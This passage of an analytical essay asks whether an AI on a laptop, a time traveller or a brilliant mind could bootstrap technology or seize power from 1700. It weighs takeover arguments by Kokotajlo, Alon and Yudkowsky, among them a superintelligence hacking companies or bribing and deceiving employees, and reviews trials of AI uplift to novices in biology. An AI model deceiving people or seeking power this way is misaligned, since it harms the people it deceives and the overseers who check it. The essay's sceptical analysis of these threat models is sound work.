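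Perhaps the town could make simpler chips. In 2021 the American hobbyist Sam Zeloof made chips with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, without an EUV machine, but he started from factory-made wafers and bought his chemicals and second-hand equipment. Chips this simple also fall far short of what the model needs. At four bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters fills 108 billion bits of memory, and ordinary computer memory uses a transistor for each bit. The town would need about 47 million chips as complex as Intel's first microprocessor, which came out in 1971 and had 2,300 transistors, just to hold the model.

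### Bootstrapping from a smithy

Bootstrapping means using simple tools to make better tools, step by step, until people can make a modern product. We know this is possible because people did get from smithies to chip factories. A good example is the flat metal plate, which machinists need as a reference for straight edges and accurate machines, but which seems to require another flat plate to make.

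The English engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised a way round this in the nineteenth century. A worker rubs two iron plates together with a little pigment between them, then scrapes down the high spots it marks. Two plates can match if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, so the worker uses three, which can all match each other only if all three are flat.

The model could explain this trick to a smith on its first morning, saving more than a century of waiting for someone to develop it. The smith would still have to cast three plates and scrape them for weeks, learning by feel how hard to press. Only then could he start on the straight edge, and after that on a lathe bed, an accurate screw and a better lathe. The instructions would help him avoid many dead ends, but he would still have to make each tool before he could make the next.

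EUV lithography shows how long even the last stage can take. A Dutch professor, Fred Bijkerk, projected the first EUV images in the Netherlands in 1990. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and formed a research consortium with ZEISS and Oxford Instruments the next year, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. Phones with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. These companies already had electricity, computers, lasers and pure chemicals. Much of that time went into finding out what worked, so a complete set of plans in 1990 would no doubt have saved them many years, but they would still have had to polish the mirrors.

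Suppose that going from a smithy to making processors takes forty consecutive stages, and good advice cuts each to two years. The work would still take eighty years, several times the life of the equipment. Both numbers are invented, and many stages could overlap, but not those that need tools made in an earlier stage. The model would probably stop running before the town could make a decent vacuum pump, let alone a processor. After that, people would have only its printed instructions to work from.

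### Can anyone write the recipe down?

The plans themselves may be incomplete, as Dean Ball argues about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Some of its information is secret, and Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish it. Ball also claims, more strongly, that other knowledge there "cannot be written down and is only held collectively". No employee has all of it, so nobody could dictate it to a model. He presents this as an example of the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the difficulty of gathering knowledge scattered among many people.

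Ball is partly describing tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. An engineer may be able to tell from the look of a test result which of thirty machines has drifted, without being able to explain how. Modern companies plan for this. ASML's *Our business strategy* says that the company keeps support engineers near its customers' factories to help them run the machines. Those customers presumably have the manuals already.

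The blogger Alon replied to Ball in *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*. Alon accepts that some expertise exists only in institutions and people's heads, but argues that a superintelligence would have many ways to obtain it. It could hack into company systems, bribe or deceive employees, set up front companies, or piece together patents and job advertisements. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb. TSMC has had leaks too. Alon writes that in 2025 nine of its engineers were caught photographing more than 1,000 images of its 2-nanometre process, its most advanced way of making chips.

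News reports confirm that there was a leak. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and others, The Standard reported. He had obtained the secrets from former coworkers to help Tokyo Electron win an equipment contract for the 2-nanometre process, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In April 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. It also sentenced four others to up to six years and fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Three of the four were TSMC engineers and the fourth worked for Tokyo Electron, according to Taiwan News. The ruling was open to appeal. It covered five people rather than nine engineers, which is a reason to be cautious about Alon's numbers.

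The case supports Alon on secrecy. A determined insider can get valuable data out of TSMC, and a superintelligence might find several such insiders. But the case is weak evidence against Ball's stronger claim, because the data went to a company that already builds chipmaking equipment and employs people who can interpret it. Chen had also worked at TSMC himself, so he brought some of the tacit knowledge with him. Similarly, espionage saved the Soviet Union time in building an atomic bomb, but it still needed its own reactors, uranium and physicists, and it tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

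TSMC does not exist in 1700, so the most favourable assumption for the AI is that someone copied all of the company's documents onto the laptop before it left. The model could then explain each step correctly, but the people it was instructing would never have seen a vacuum pump and would have no experienced engineers to visit when the first wafer failed.

A keeper can copy the model to a spare laptop in under a minute, but only onto hardware that came in the crate. The town can't make replacements, so each permanent failure leaves one fewer machine. The model can give advice for perhaps twenty years to anyone willing to listen.

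## A time traveller with modern knowledge but no modern tools

Suppose instead that a person from 2026 arrives on the quay with nothing but ordinary clothes. This traveller is no cleverer than the townspeople. Unlike the laptop, they need no electricity and can work with their hands, but they can remember far less than a disk can store.

In *Cultural accumulation* (2020), Katja Grace doubts that such a traveller could take over the world, partly because most people know so little about their own technology. A modern person has seen thousands of inventions that nobody in 1200 had imagined, but Grace guesses that at short notice they could rebuild nothing as advanced as a nutcracker, which people in 1200 probably already had.

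Experts would do only a little better, because most technology depends on other technology. Someone who builds bicycles as a hobby could probably work with local craftsmen in 1200 to demonstrate the idea using wood, cast iron and leather. But the result would hardly be rideable without machines to make the parts. An engineer who designs microwave ovens would be unable to build even a crude one.

Grace then imagines sending all of 2020 society back to 1200, with every specialist but none of the equipment. She suspects even this might fail. Each generation inherits tools and instructions for using them to make slightly better ones. Once the better tools exist, people stop teaching the old methods. The instructions that survive in 2020 may explain how to make 2020 products with 2020 tools, but not how to start with the tools of 1200. One reader replied that historians and archaeologists still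 study the old methods, and that people still know how to smelt bronze.

The British designer Thomas Thwaites ran into this problem when he tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials, as he describes in *The Toaster Project* (2011). He took apart a toaster that had cost £3.94, found about 400 parts, and limited himself to five materials: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. Modern metallurgy textbooks were little use because their methods require an industrial plant, and he got more help from Agricola's *De re metallica*, a treatise on mining from 1556. His first furnace produced iron too brittle to hammer, so he turned to a microwave oven. He got his nickel by melting coins and his plastic by melting scrap. After nine months and nearly £1,200, he plugged the toaster into the mains, and the heating element melted within seconds.

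Thwaites needed an old book because newer ones left out the steps he was missing, as Grace would expect. But the old book had survived, which supports the reader's reply to her. Unlike the river town, Thwaites also had no trained smith.

### The bicycle bet

Grace mentions that people famously don't know what a bicycle looks like. In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle and to pick the correct version from several pictures. Many ran the chain around both wheels or fixed the front wheel to the frame so that it could not steer. Cycling experts still made some mistakes, as did people with a real bicycle in front of them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found something similar in 2002 with zips, locks and flush toilets. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered the rating after having to write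 out how the thing worked.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, thought such tests were weak evidence of what a time traveller could do. He might fail to draw a bicycle in five minutes, but he was very confident that he could work out the design in a day or two of thinking and experimenting. Another reader found that confidence wild and offered to bet against him at even odds, and they agreed on $500. Habryka could work with a friend who was no bicycle expert, but neither could look at a bicycle or read about one. They did not define exactly what would count as success, but one idea was that an expert would list the important features in advance and the drawing would have to include about 90 per cent of them.

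Habryka and a friend filmed themselves working on it. They avoided his back garden because there were bicycles in it. The bettors called off the bet because the videos did not show clearly enough whether the two understood the machine.

Even a clear win would have answered only the easier half of the question. Habryka's opponent said the most surprising result would be a decent bicycle built in a month from hardware-shop materials, and nobody attempted that. Other readers noted that a useful bicycle also needs ball bearings, good roads and rubber tyres. A traveller in 1700 might do better to copy the wooden running machine that Karl von Drais built in 1817. It had two wheels, one behind the other, a steering bar and no pedals, and a good wheelwright could have made one a century earlier.

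### How small a lead is enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress, accepted part of Grace's argument but still thought the right person could take over the world. In his view, that person would only need to equip an army, or perhaps just its best troops, with technology slightly better than the local kind, rather than rebuild the 21st century. They could then take over a region and use its army to take over as much of the world as its ships and horses could reach.

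Kokotajlo has in mind a well-prepared traveller with political and social skill, not a random one. Such a person would not need most modern technology, because a few advantages would be enough. Rediscovery is also much easier than discovery. Kokotajlo puts someone who knows that a thing is possible "90% of the way there", and someone who also remembers roughly how it looked and worked at 99%. He does not mean these figures literally, and the toaster example suggests that the last 1% can take a long time.

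Kokotajlo agrees that the task gets harder further back in time, but mainly because older transport makes it slower to reach the rest of the world. He thinks the right person might need about 20 years or less starting from 1700, and that it might be possible in 200 years starting from the Stone Age. The Stone Age version also requires an organisation that stays loyal to the plan for several generations after the founder's death.

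Twenty years from 1700 also looks very optimistic. A ship took about six months to sail from England to China, so a ruler in London could exchange letters with a governor there perhaps twenty times in that time. When another reader objected that distant subordinates are hard to control, Kokotajlo answered that European kings had the same trouble with their colonial governors, and the conquered peoples still lost. But most of those conquests took generations.

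One reader thought 1700 would be a harder starting point than an earlier century, because rival states could already copy anything useful and someone like Louis XIV would soon hear of the traveller's inventions. The spread of the socket bayonet, which lets a soldier fire with the blade attached, supports this. French troops began to use it in the late 1680s, and by about 1710 it had replaced the pike in most western European armies.

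Kokotajlo concedes that a lone traveller would be much worse off than the conquistadors, his main precedent, who arrived in the hundreds with their equipment. He estimates that going from one person to the whole world takes roughly eight tenfold increases, so gaining a few hundred followers covers the first two. A reader went further, claiming that the gap between being alone and having two dozen people is larger than the gap between two dozen and a million.

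The traveller would be vulnerable as soon as they arrived in the river town. Under the Settlement Act of 1662, magistrates could order the removal of a newcomer who seemed likely to need poor relief, and a stranger with no money, trade or relatives would fit that description. Smallpox was common, and most travellers under 55 would have no protection because Britain stopped routine vaccination against it in 1971. A traveller with a mild case of a modern virus might also start an epidemic among people with no immunity to it, causing mass death without planning to or using any modern knowledge.

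Kokotajlo used the time traveller to defend the view that an advanced AI could take over the world starting with few resources, if it had a moderate lead over its rivals in intelligence or technology. His argument gives the traveller both knowledge and unusual political skill, so it is hard to tell which of them would account for the traveller's success.

### Steel and harvests

Another reader explained why knowledge alone would not quickly produce an industrial economy. The Bessemer converter, patented in 1856, made steel cheap by blowing air through molten iron. But building one requires tons of steel made by a more expensive method, and heavy parts from other factories. The reader estimated that a commoner's life savings in a medieval economy would buy about a kilogram of steel. Most people also had to farm to stay alive, which left few workers and little food for anyone building furnaces.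 Some of the raw materials were in distant countries.

Growth compounds in an economy like this, because each year's tools help make the next year's. If a country's stock of workshops and machines grows by 3 per cent a year, it takes about 156 years to increase a hundredfold. At 10 per cent, it takes about 48 years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far knowledge can raise the growth rate before the harvest limits it.

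The readers' guesses were far apart. One thought that good instructions could fit every twenty years of progress into one year, which would take a society from 1200 to 2020 in 41 years. The reader who had brought up steel guessed three to ten generations, or roughly 75 to 250 years, even if everyone had a modern education and nobody fought a war. That reader called the guess very uninformed, and nobody offered a calculation that would settle the question. Kokotajlo pointed out that a ruler who wanted only better weapons would need far less growth than either guess assumes.

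Novelists explored both positions long before this exchange. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, a foreman at an arms factory, wakes up in sixth-century England. He saves himself from the stake by predicting an eclipse, becomes the king's chief minister and builds schools, factories and telephones. When the Church turns the country against him, only his assistant and 52 boys stay loyal. They kill 25,000 knights with electric fences and Gatling guns, and are then trapped behind the bodies. Twain lets Morgan make any machine, so the book doesn't address the difficulty of building them without modern tools. It is more convincing about politics, since Morgan can cause mass death with a few dozen followers but can't keep control of the country.

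L. Sprague de Camp was more careful in *Lest Darkness Fall* (1941). His hero, an archaeologist in Rome in the year 535, teaches a banker's clerks Arabic numerals and double-entry bookkeeping in return for a loan. He distils brandy, builds a printing press and a chain of signal towers, and slowly gains political power, but his attempts to make a clock, gunpowder and a cannon fail. Poul Anderson took Grace's side in *The Man Who Came Early* (1956), where a storm carries an American soldier to Viking Iceland. The soldier has studied engineering, but he lacks the tools to make the tools he would need, and the local people work iron and sail ships better than he does. He shoots a man in a quarrel, becomes an outlaw and dies. These stories aren't evidence, since each author chose the ending, but the three heroes differ more in preparation and luck than in intelligence.

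### Tacit knowledge and a trial with novices

Anderson's soldier knows more theory than the smith but is useless at the forge, because he lacks the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, used cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the sharpness of the turn depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Polanyi could write down this rule, but nobody learns to ride by reading it.

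Scientists also depend on such skill. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser, and some that had such contact still failed.

An AI might overcome part of this problem because, unlike an article, it can answer questions at every step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them what result to reach but not how to reach it. They randomly assigned 76 people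 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members usually got further before failing. In the task where it did best, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group.

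Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 20 per cent of novices can do with the internet alone, AI could therefore have lowered the rate to 15 per cent or raised it to 52. A tenfold improvement is very unlikely, at least with those models and users.

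One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The same post warns that such trials may overestimate or underestimate what AI does outside them, and proposes running them about twice a year. This trial may have produced an underestimate because many participants were slow to learn how to use the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photos of their work.

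*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, indicates that clumsy hands may have been less of a problem than the result first suggests. One task began with a choice of materials, which participants could have made at a desk. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the manual step may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied.

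According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Nobody seems to have published a hands-on trial with those models yet. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares newer models, but on a programming task. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

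The benefit of AI help is much clearer in work that people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tests. But the novices with AI often scored lower than the models did alone, so they didn't get the full benefit of the models' advice.

Unlike these volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates, a smith in 1700 has trained hands and can judge hot iron by its colour. He would be a novice only in the theory, which should make advice more useful to him. But Hong and colleagues supplied a complete laboratory with every material, and in 1700 getting the materials would be much of the work. Both groups in the trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a movement after watching it than after reading a description.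 A laptop taken to 1700 would therefore probably be more useful with some videos on it.

### What each invention needs

These cases suggest sorting inventions by what they need from the people already there.

| What it needs | Examples that would be new or neglected in 1700 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An idea and someone willing to try it | Hand-washing by doctors, lemon juice against scurvy, cowpox vaccination | Persuading people |
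| Skilled craftsmen | Running machine, signal towers with telescopes, hot-air balloon, better rifle bullets | Money, trial and error |
| An industry | Cheap steel, mass-produced ball bearings, penicillin for a whole army | Decades of building tools and supply chains |

What belongs in the table depends on when the traveller arrives. De Camp's hero made his fortune from double-entry bookkeeping in 535. Luca Pacioli described the method in a printed book in 1494, so an English merchant in 1700 would not have paid a stranger to explain it.

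Ideas that need no equipment can still take a long time to spread, even when their advocates have better standing than an unknown time traveller would. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on his own ship, and they stayed far healthier than the crews of his other ships. The navy did not issue it regularly until 1795. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. The death rate in his ward fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent that summer, but many of his colleagues still rejected his explanation.

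A laptop would be far more useful for navigation than a traveller's memory. Sailors could in principle find their longitude by measuring the angle between the Moon and a star and looking it up in a table. Astronomers knew this method well before 1700 but could not predict the Moon's position accurately enough to make the table, and no traveller would have memorised decades of lunar positions. A laptop could calculate them, and a printer could sell the tables to captains. They might sell for a lot, since Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea.

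The inventions that matter most for large-scale harm are those within reach of craftsmen. Rifles in 1700 were accurate but slow to load, because the ball had to fit the barrel tightly. In the 1840s the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié developed a bullet that slides in easily and expands when the gun fires. Gunsmiths in 1700 could have cast such bullets after some experiments, and a rich patron could have equipped a few hundred men with rifles and the new bullets. This is roughly the small lead Kokotajlo has in mind. But an enemy who picked up an unfired bullet after the first battle could have copied it within months, since his gunsmiths were just as good.

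To stay ahead, the traveller would need another invention ready by then, and another after that. A well-prepared person might remember five or six in enough detail to guide a craftsman. The laptop could keep supplying them as long as it worked and somebody with money and soldiers still wanted its advice.

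## A brilliant mind without modern knowledge

The time traveller has modern knowledge and ordinary intelligence. To see what intelligence can do by itself, we can consider the opposite case, an exceptional mind with only the knowledge of its own time. Dean Ball's essay of March 2026 imagines such a mind, a pupil of Aristotle who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000. Ball doubts that the pupil would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because most of it does not follow from first principles. He claims that Yudkowsky expects the child to succeed, but he cites only the line about the 11th century fighting the 21st, which is about war between unequal technologies.

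The IQ figures mean "extremely clever". Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 300 is more than thirteen standard deviations above average, and no test could measure it. Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. He suspects that machines will be better at this than people within ten years, but he thinks that even an extremely intelligent mind has to test its ideas against the world.

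Two of Aristotle's mistakes show what reasoning can and can't do. He taught that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and Galileo later found a contradiction in this by reasoning alone. If you tie a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. Noticing this contradiction takes no special knowledge. Aristotle also wrote that men have more teeth than women. Reasoning can't correct that mistake, but anyone could correct it by counting the teeth in a few people's mouths.

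Most of modern science is more like the teeth, except that the facts are much harder to get at. To find out that germs cause disease, the child would need a good microscope, which requires better glass than any Greek workshop made.

### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball supports his view with computational irreducibility, a concept from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result without going through all the steps. The Moon's motion is mostly reducible, since an astronomer can put a date into a formula and get a fairly accurate position without calculating the days in between. Wolfram's standard example of an irreducible process starts with a row of black and white squares. A simple rule sets the colour of each square in the next row from the three squares above it, and the pattern soon looks random. Nobody has found a way to get the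 middle square of row one million without computing the rows before it, or proved that none exists.

Ball gives the example of a dry, mountainous planet that will soon have an atmosphere and rain. You show a superintelligent AI a map of the planet and ask exactly where the rivers, lakes and oceans will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could give the answer sooner than waiting the 50 years would.

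That is a stronger claim than irreducibility supports. Predicting an irreducible process means working through every step, but a computer may still do that faster than nature. Weather centres compute ten days of weather in an hour or two. Their forecasts go wrong largely because they don't know today's weather exactly, and small errors grow. If the errors double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately adds only two days to the forecast. Predicting the rivers would have the same problem, because a boulder missing from the map could send a stream down the other side of a hill, and intelligence alone would not reveal the boulder. Ball is therefore probably right that exact prediction would fail, but mainly because it would need exact measurements.

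He also rules out rough answers, which are often good enough. For example, anyone with a good height map could mark the main valleys and the basins that will fill with water. Alon similarly objects in *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* that a superintelligence would not have to predict complex systems perfectly, only handle them better than people do. This is a good reply where the AI has human rivals. A merchant in 1700 who guessed next year's grain price a little better than his competitors would get rich. The reply is weaker where the obstacle is physical, because a boiler that can't hold the pressure will burst even if it is better than everyone else's.

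### Three frames of a falling apple

Ball also accuses Yudkowsky of claiming that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few still frames of an apple falling from a tree. The claim comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* and concerns general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to grow brighter or dimmer, one star per second, and each change gives one bit of a message. After about seven weeks, people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives. From a handful of pictures, they work out that the senders live in a space with five dimensions, and they also work out how objects move there.

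Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first if it also saw a bent blade of grass. He adds that it might not favor relativity over Newton's theory.

Ball's paraphrase is only partly fair. He is right about the number of frames and about how bold the claim is. But "infer" suggests that the AI would conclude that relativity is true, whereas Yudkowsky says only that the AI would be considering it. It takes imagination and mathematics to think of a hypothesis, but it takes evidence to prefer it to its rivals, and the apple supplies practically none. For a fall of one metre, the effects that distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's are about

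gh/c² = 9.81 × 1 / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

as large as the fall itself, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h the height and c the speed of light. The two predicted positions therefore differ by less than the width of a proton, which no webcam could detect.

The blogger titotal, who wrote an essay about this passage, reads it as part of a general point about how powerful superintelligences could be. Critics have asked why such a mind would think of relativity at all, since Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and fits the frames just as well. Yudkowsky could answer that a mind with enough computing power would also consider many complicated hypotheses, but relativity would then be one of a very large number.

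Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit on how much one can learn from data. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can at best single out one possibility in about a million. A photograph contains millions of bits, which is plenty. But the bits also have to be relevant to the question, as he notes, and those in a picture of an apple have almost nothing to do with whether Newton or Einstein is right.

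The people in the story also have far more help than Aristotle's pupil. They start with a whole civilisation's mathematics and physics. After they persuade the aliens to give them internet access, they learn from the experiments in the aliens' physics papers. They then gain physical power through laboratories that make proteins to order, much the same route that Yudkowsky later described in TIME. So even in his story, the brilliant minds depend on other people's experiments and laboratories.

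### What could people have worked out by 1800?

Some people think the evidence for modern physics was available long before anyone understood it. In an online argument about whether scientists in the 1800s could have foreseen the effects of nuclear weapons, one participant pointed out that a bomb that ignited its surroundings would have been consistent with everything they had observed. Another replied that the scientists had plenty of information and lacked only the reasoning, and that a superintelligence could have worked out quantum mechanics from light, alchemy and the colours that metals give to a flame.

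Hydrogen offers some support for this. When it glows, it gives off light at only a few wavelengths. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had measurements of four of them and found a formula that fitted them all:

wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr explained the formula with a quantum theory of the atom. The four wavelengths therefore contained an important clue to quantum physics, and a cleverer reader might have found the explanation in less than 28 years. But other people first had to measure the wavelengths, using glass plates with thousands of fine parallel lines. Nobody had those measurements in 1800, and nobody could have obtained them just by looking at a coloured flame.

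The evidence for relativity was also incomplete. By 1700 Newton had used pendulums to show that gravity accelerates different materials equally, to about one part in a thousand. The Danish astronomer Ole Rømer had argued from the timing of one of Jupiter's moons that light takes time to travel. But the evidence that light has the same speed for every observer came only with nineteenth-century work on electricity, magnetism and light. A brilliant person in 1700 could have speculated about something like relativity but would have had no good reason to believe it.

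Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, draws a different lesson from Einstein. He thinks language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are rapidly getting better at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. He chose general relativity as his case study because Einstein had so few observations. If Zahavy is right, relativity is an awkward example for Ball, because a good idea was harder to find than an experiment. Even so, Einstein checked his theory against the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had recorded for generations.

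Natural selection better supports the view that reasoning was the main shortage. Farmers had bred animals for thousands of years, and anyone could see that more young are born than survive. When the biologist Thomas Huxley read Darwin's explanation, he thought himself extremely stupid for not having thought of it. People had also gambled since antiquity, but mathematicians didn't begin to work out the theory of probability until the 1650s. Aristotle's pupil could have discovered both ideas, but neither would have given him a weapon.

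### Humans and chimpanzees

Another argument for the power of intelligence compares species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their weight, yet people decide whether chimpanzees have any forest left. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), citing Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as signs that humans control their surroundings as no other species does. He credits this control to our ability to plan, learn, communicate and cooperate, and warns that creating agents much more intelligent than us is playing with fire.

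David Chapman, a former AI researcher, disputes the history in his book *Better without AI*. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture, and a rise in inborn intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the industrial revolution.

Chapman is right that humans gained most of their power recently. Our species is about 300,000 years old, began farming around 12,000 years ago and has used steam engines for little more than 300 years. But he underrates hunter-gatherers. Long before farming, people had settled Australia and the Americas and had probably helped wipe out many of the large animals there, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Those people relied on spears, fire, boats and warm clothing, which no one person could have invented from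 nothing.

Carlsmith says our abilities work through the culture and technology we inherit. Chimpanzees inherit a little culture too. Some learn from their elders to crack nuts with stones, but chimpanzees rarely improve much on what they learn. Human brains are about three times as large and seem to be necessary for culture to accumulate, but the accumulation still took thousands of generations.

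A 2007 experiment supports this combined view. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of social skills, including learning from a demonstration. The demonstrators were human, which may have put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that children's biggest advantage over chimpanzees at this age is in learning from other people.

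Intelligent adults can fail badly without local knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived well in the same place, partly on flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers had plenty of nardoo and ate it too, but they probably left out preparation steps that made it safe, and they died of malnutrition. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

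The species argument is good evidence that intelligence can lead to enormous power over many generations and through many people, but weaker evidence about what one mind can do in one lifetime. A single human baby raised by chimpanzees would not grow up to gain power over them. Aristotle's pupil would do better, because he would share a language with his neighbours and inherit what they knew. An AI with thousands of fast copies might build up a culture of its own far more quickly than people did, but it would still have to test its ideas about the physical world.

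### Luuk's model of discovery

Luuk tries to calculate how much intelligence speeds up discovery when ideas need testing. He begins with Archimedes, whom he considers as able as Einstein, and who found the law of the lever and came close to calculus in the third century BC. On an illustrative scale where prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and the discovery of relativity is step 1,000, Luuk puts Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes had no algebraic notation, no accurate records of the planets and no results from Michelson and Morley, who measured the speed of light in different directions in 1887. Luuk concludes that Archimedes could not have reached relativity in one lifetime, however intelligent he was.

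The example doesn't quite show that. If Archimedes was as intelligent as Einstein, knowledge explains the difference between them, but a mind far beyond both might have got further. It might have invented algebra and calculus by reasoning alone, but it could not have compiled the planetary records that way, since they took the astronomer Tycho Brahe decades of observation.

In Luuk's model, an agent has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. The speed-up from greater intelligence is

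M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Here b₁ is the probability that the more intelligent agent deliberately picks the best hypothesis available, and b₂ is the same probability for the less intelligent agent. Otherwise, each picks at random. The share of hypotheses in the pool that would lead to progress is r, so a random pick succeeds with probability r. M is how many times sooner the more intelligent agent can expect its next success. With b₁ = 0.9, b₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the result is

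M = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.905 / 0.145 ≈ 6.2

As good hypotheses get rarer, M rises towards 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 but never passes it. If half the hypotheses are good, M is only 1.7, because even a poor chooser often succeeds.

The ceiling of 9 follows from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. Luuk also models a "naive" agent with b₂ = 0.009, against which the ceiling is 100. Nobody has measured these numbers for Newton or for an AI. The formula also implies that even a perfect chooser can be at most 1/r times as fast as someone who picks blindly. That limit is 20 times when r = 0.05, but it could be enormous in drug research, for which Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible molecules.

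Luuk then ran a simulation with 100 real hypotheses, some of which the agent could test only after confirming others. In the harder scenarios, the agent started with 10 per cent of them confirmed and faced nine useless hypotheses for every real one. An agent that chose perfectly (b = 1) took an average of 9.4 time units in a digital domain, such as searching for software flaws, and 902 in a physical one.

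This gap of nearly a hundredfold comes mostly from the simulation's inputs. Luuk set each test to take 1 unit in the digital domain and 100 in the physical domain, and the perfect chooser needed about nine tests in each. He also made the hypotheses interact more strongly in the physical domain. So the simulation can't show that physical tests are slow, but that is a reasonable assumption for most of chemistry, medicine and engineering.

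Comparing agents within the physical domain is more useful. An ordinary agent, with b = 0.1, needed 8,753 units there. If a test takes 100 days, about as long as a crop of spring barley, then one unit is a day, and the ordinary agent would finish in 24 years and the perfect chooser in two and a half. One laptop would probably last five to ten years in the river town, so better choices could decide whether a project finished before the laptop failed.

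Luuk also simulated ten points where an agent had to wait for permission. In the digital domain, the cleverer agent (b = 0.9) then took 51.5 units of time instead of 10.5, while the less clever one (b = 0.1) took 146 instead of 90. The cleverer agent went from being 8.6 times as fast as the other to 2.8 times as fast, because it wasted little time on bad ideas and so spent most of its time waiting. A genius in 1700 who needed a bishop's consent or a patron's money would have been in a similar position.

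### Designing a better test

In Luuk's model, intelligence helps an agent choose which hypothesis to test but never helps it design a faster test. Luuk admits that this is the model's strongest assumption. He argues that anyone who invents a faster method must first spend time checking that it works. But the inventor only has to do this once, and the method then saves time on every later test. Nine tests of 100 days each take 900 days. An agent that spends 200 days developing a method that takes only ten days per test could finish all nine in 290 days.

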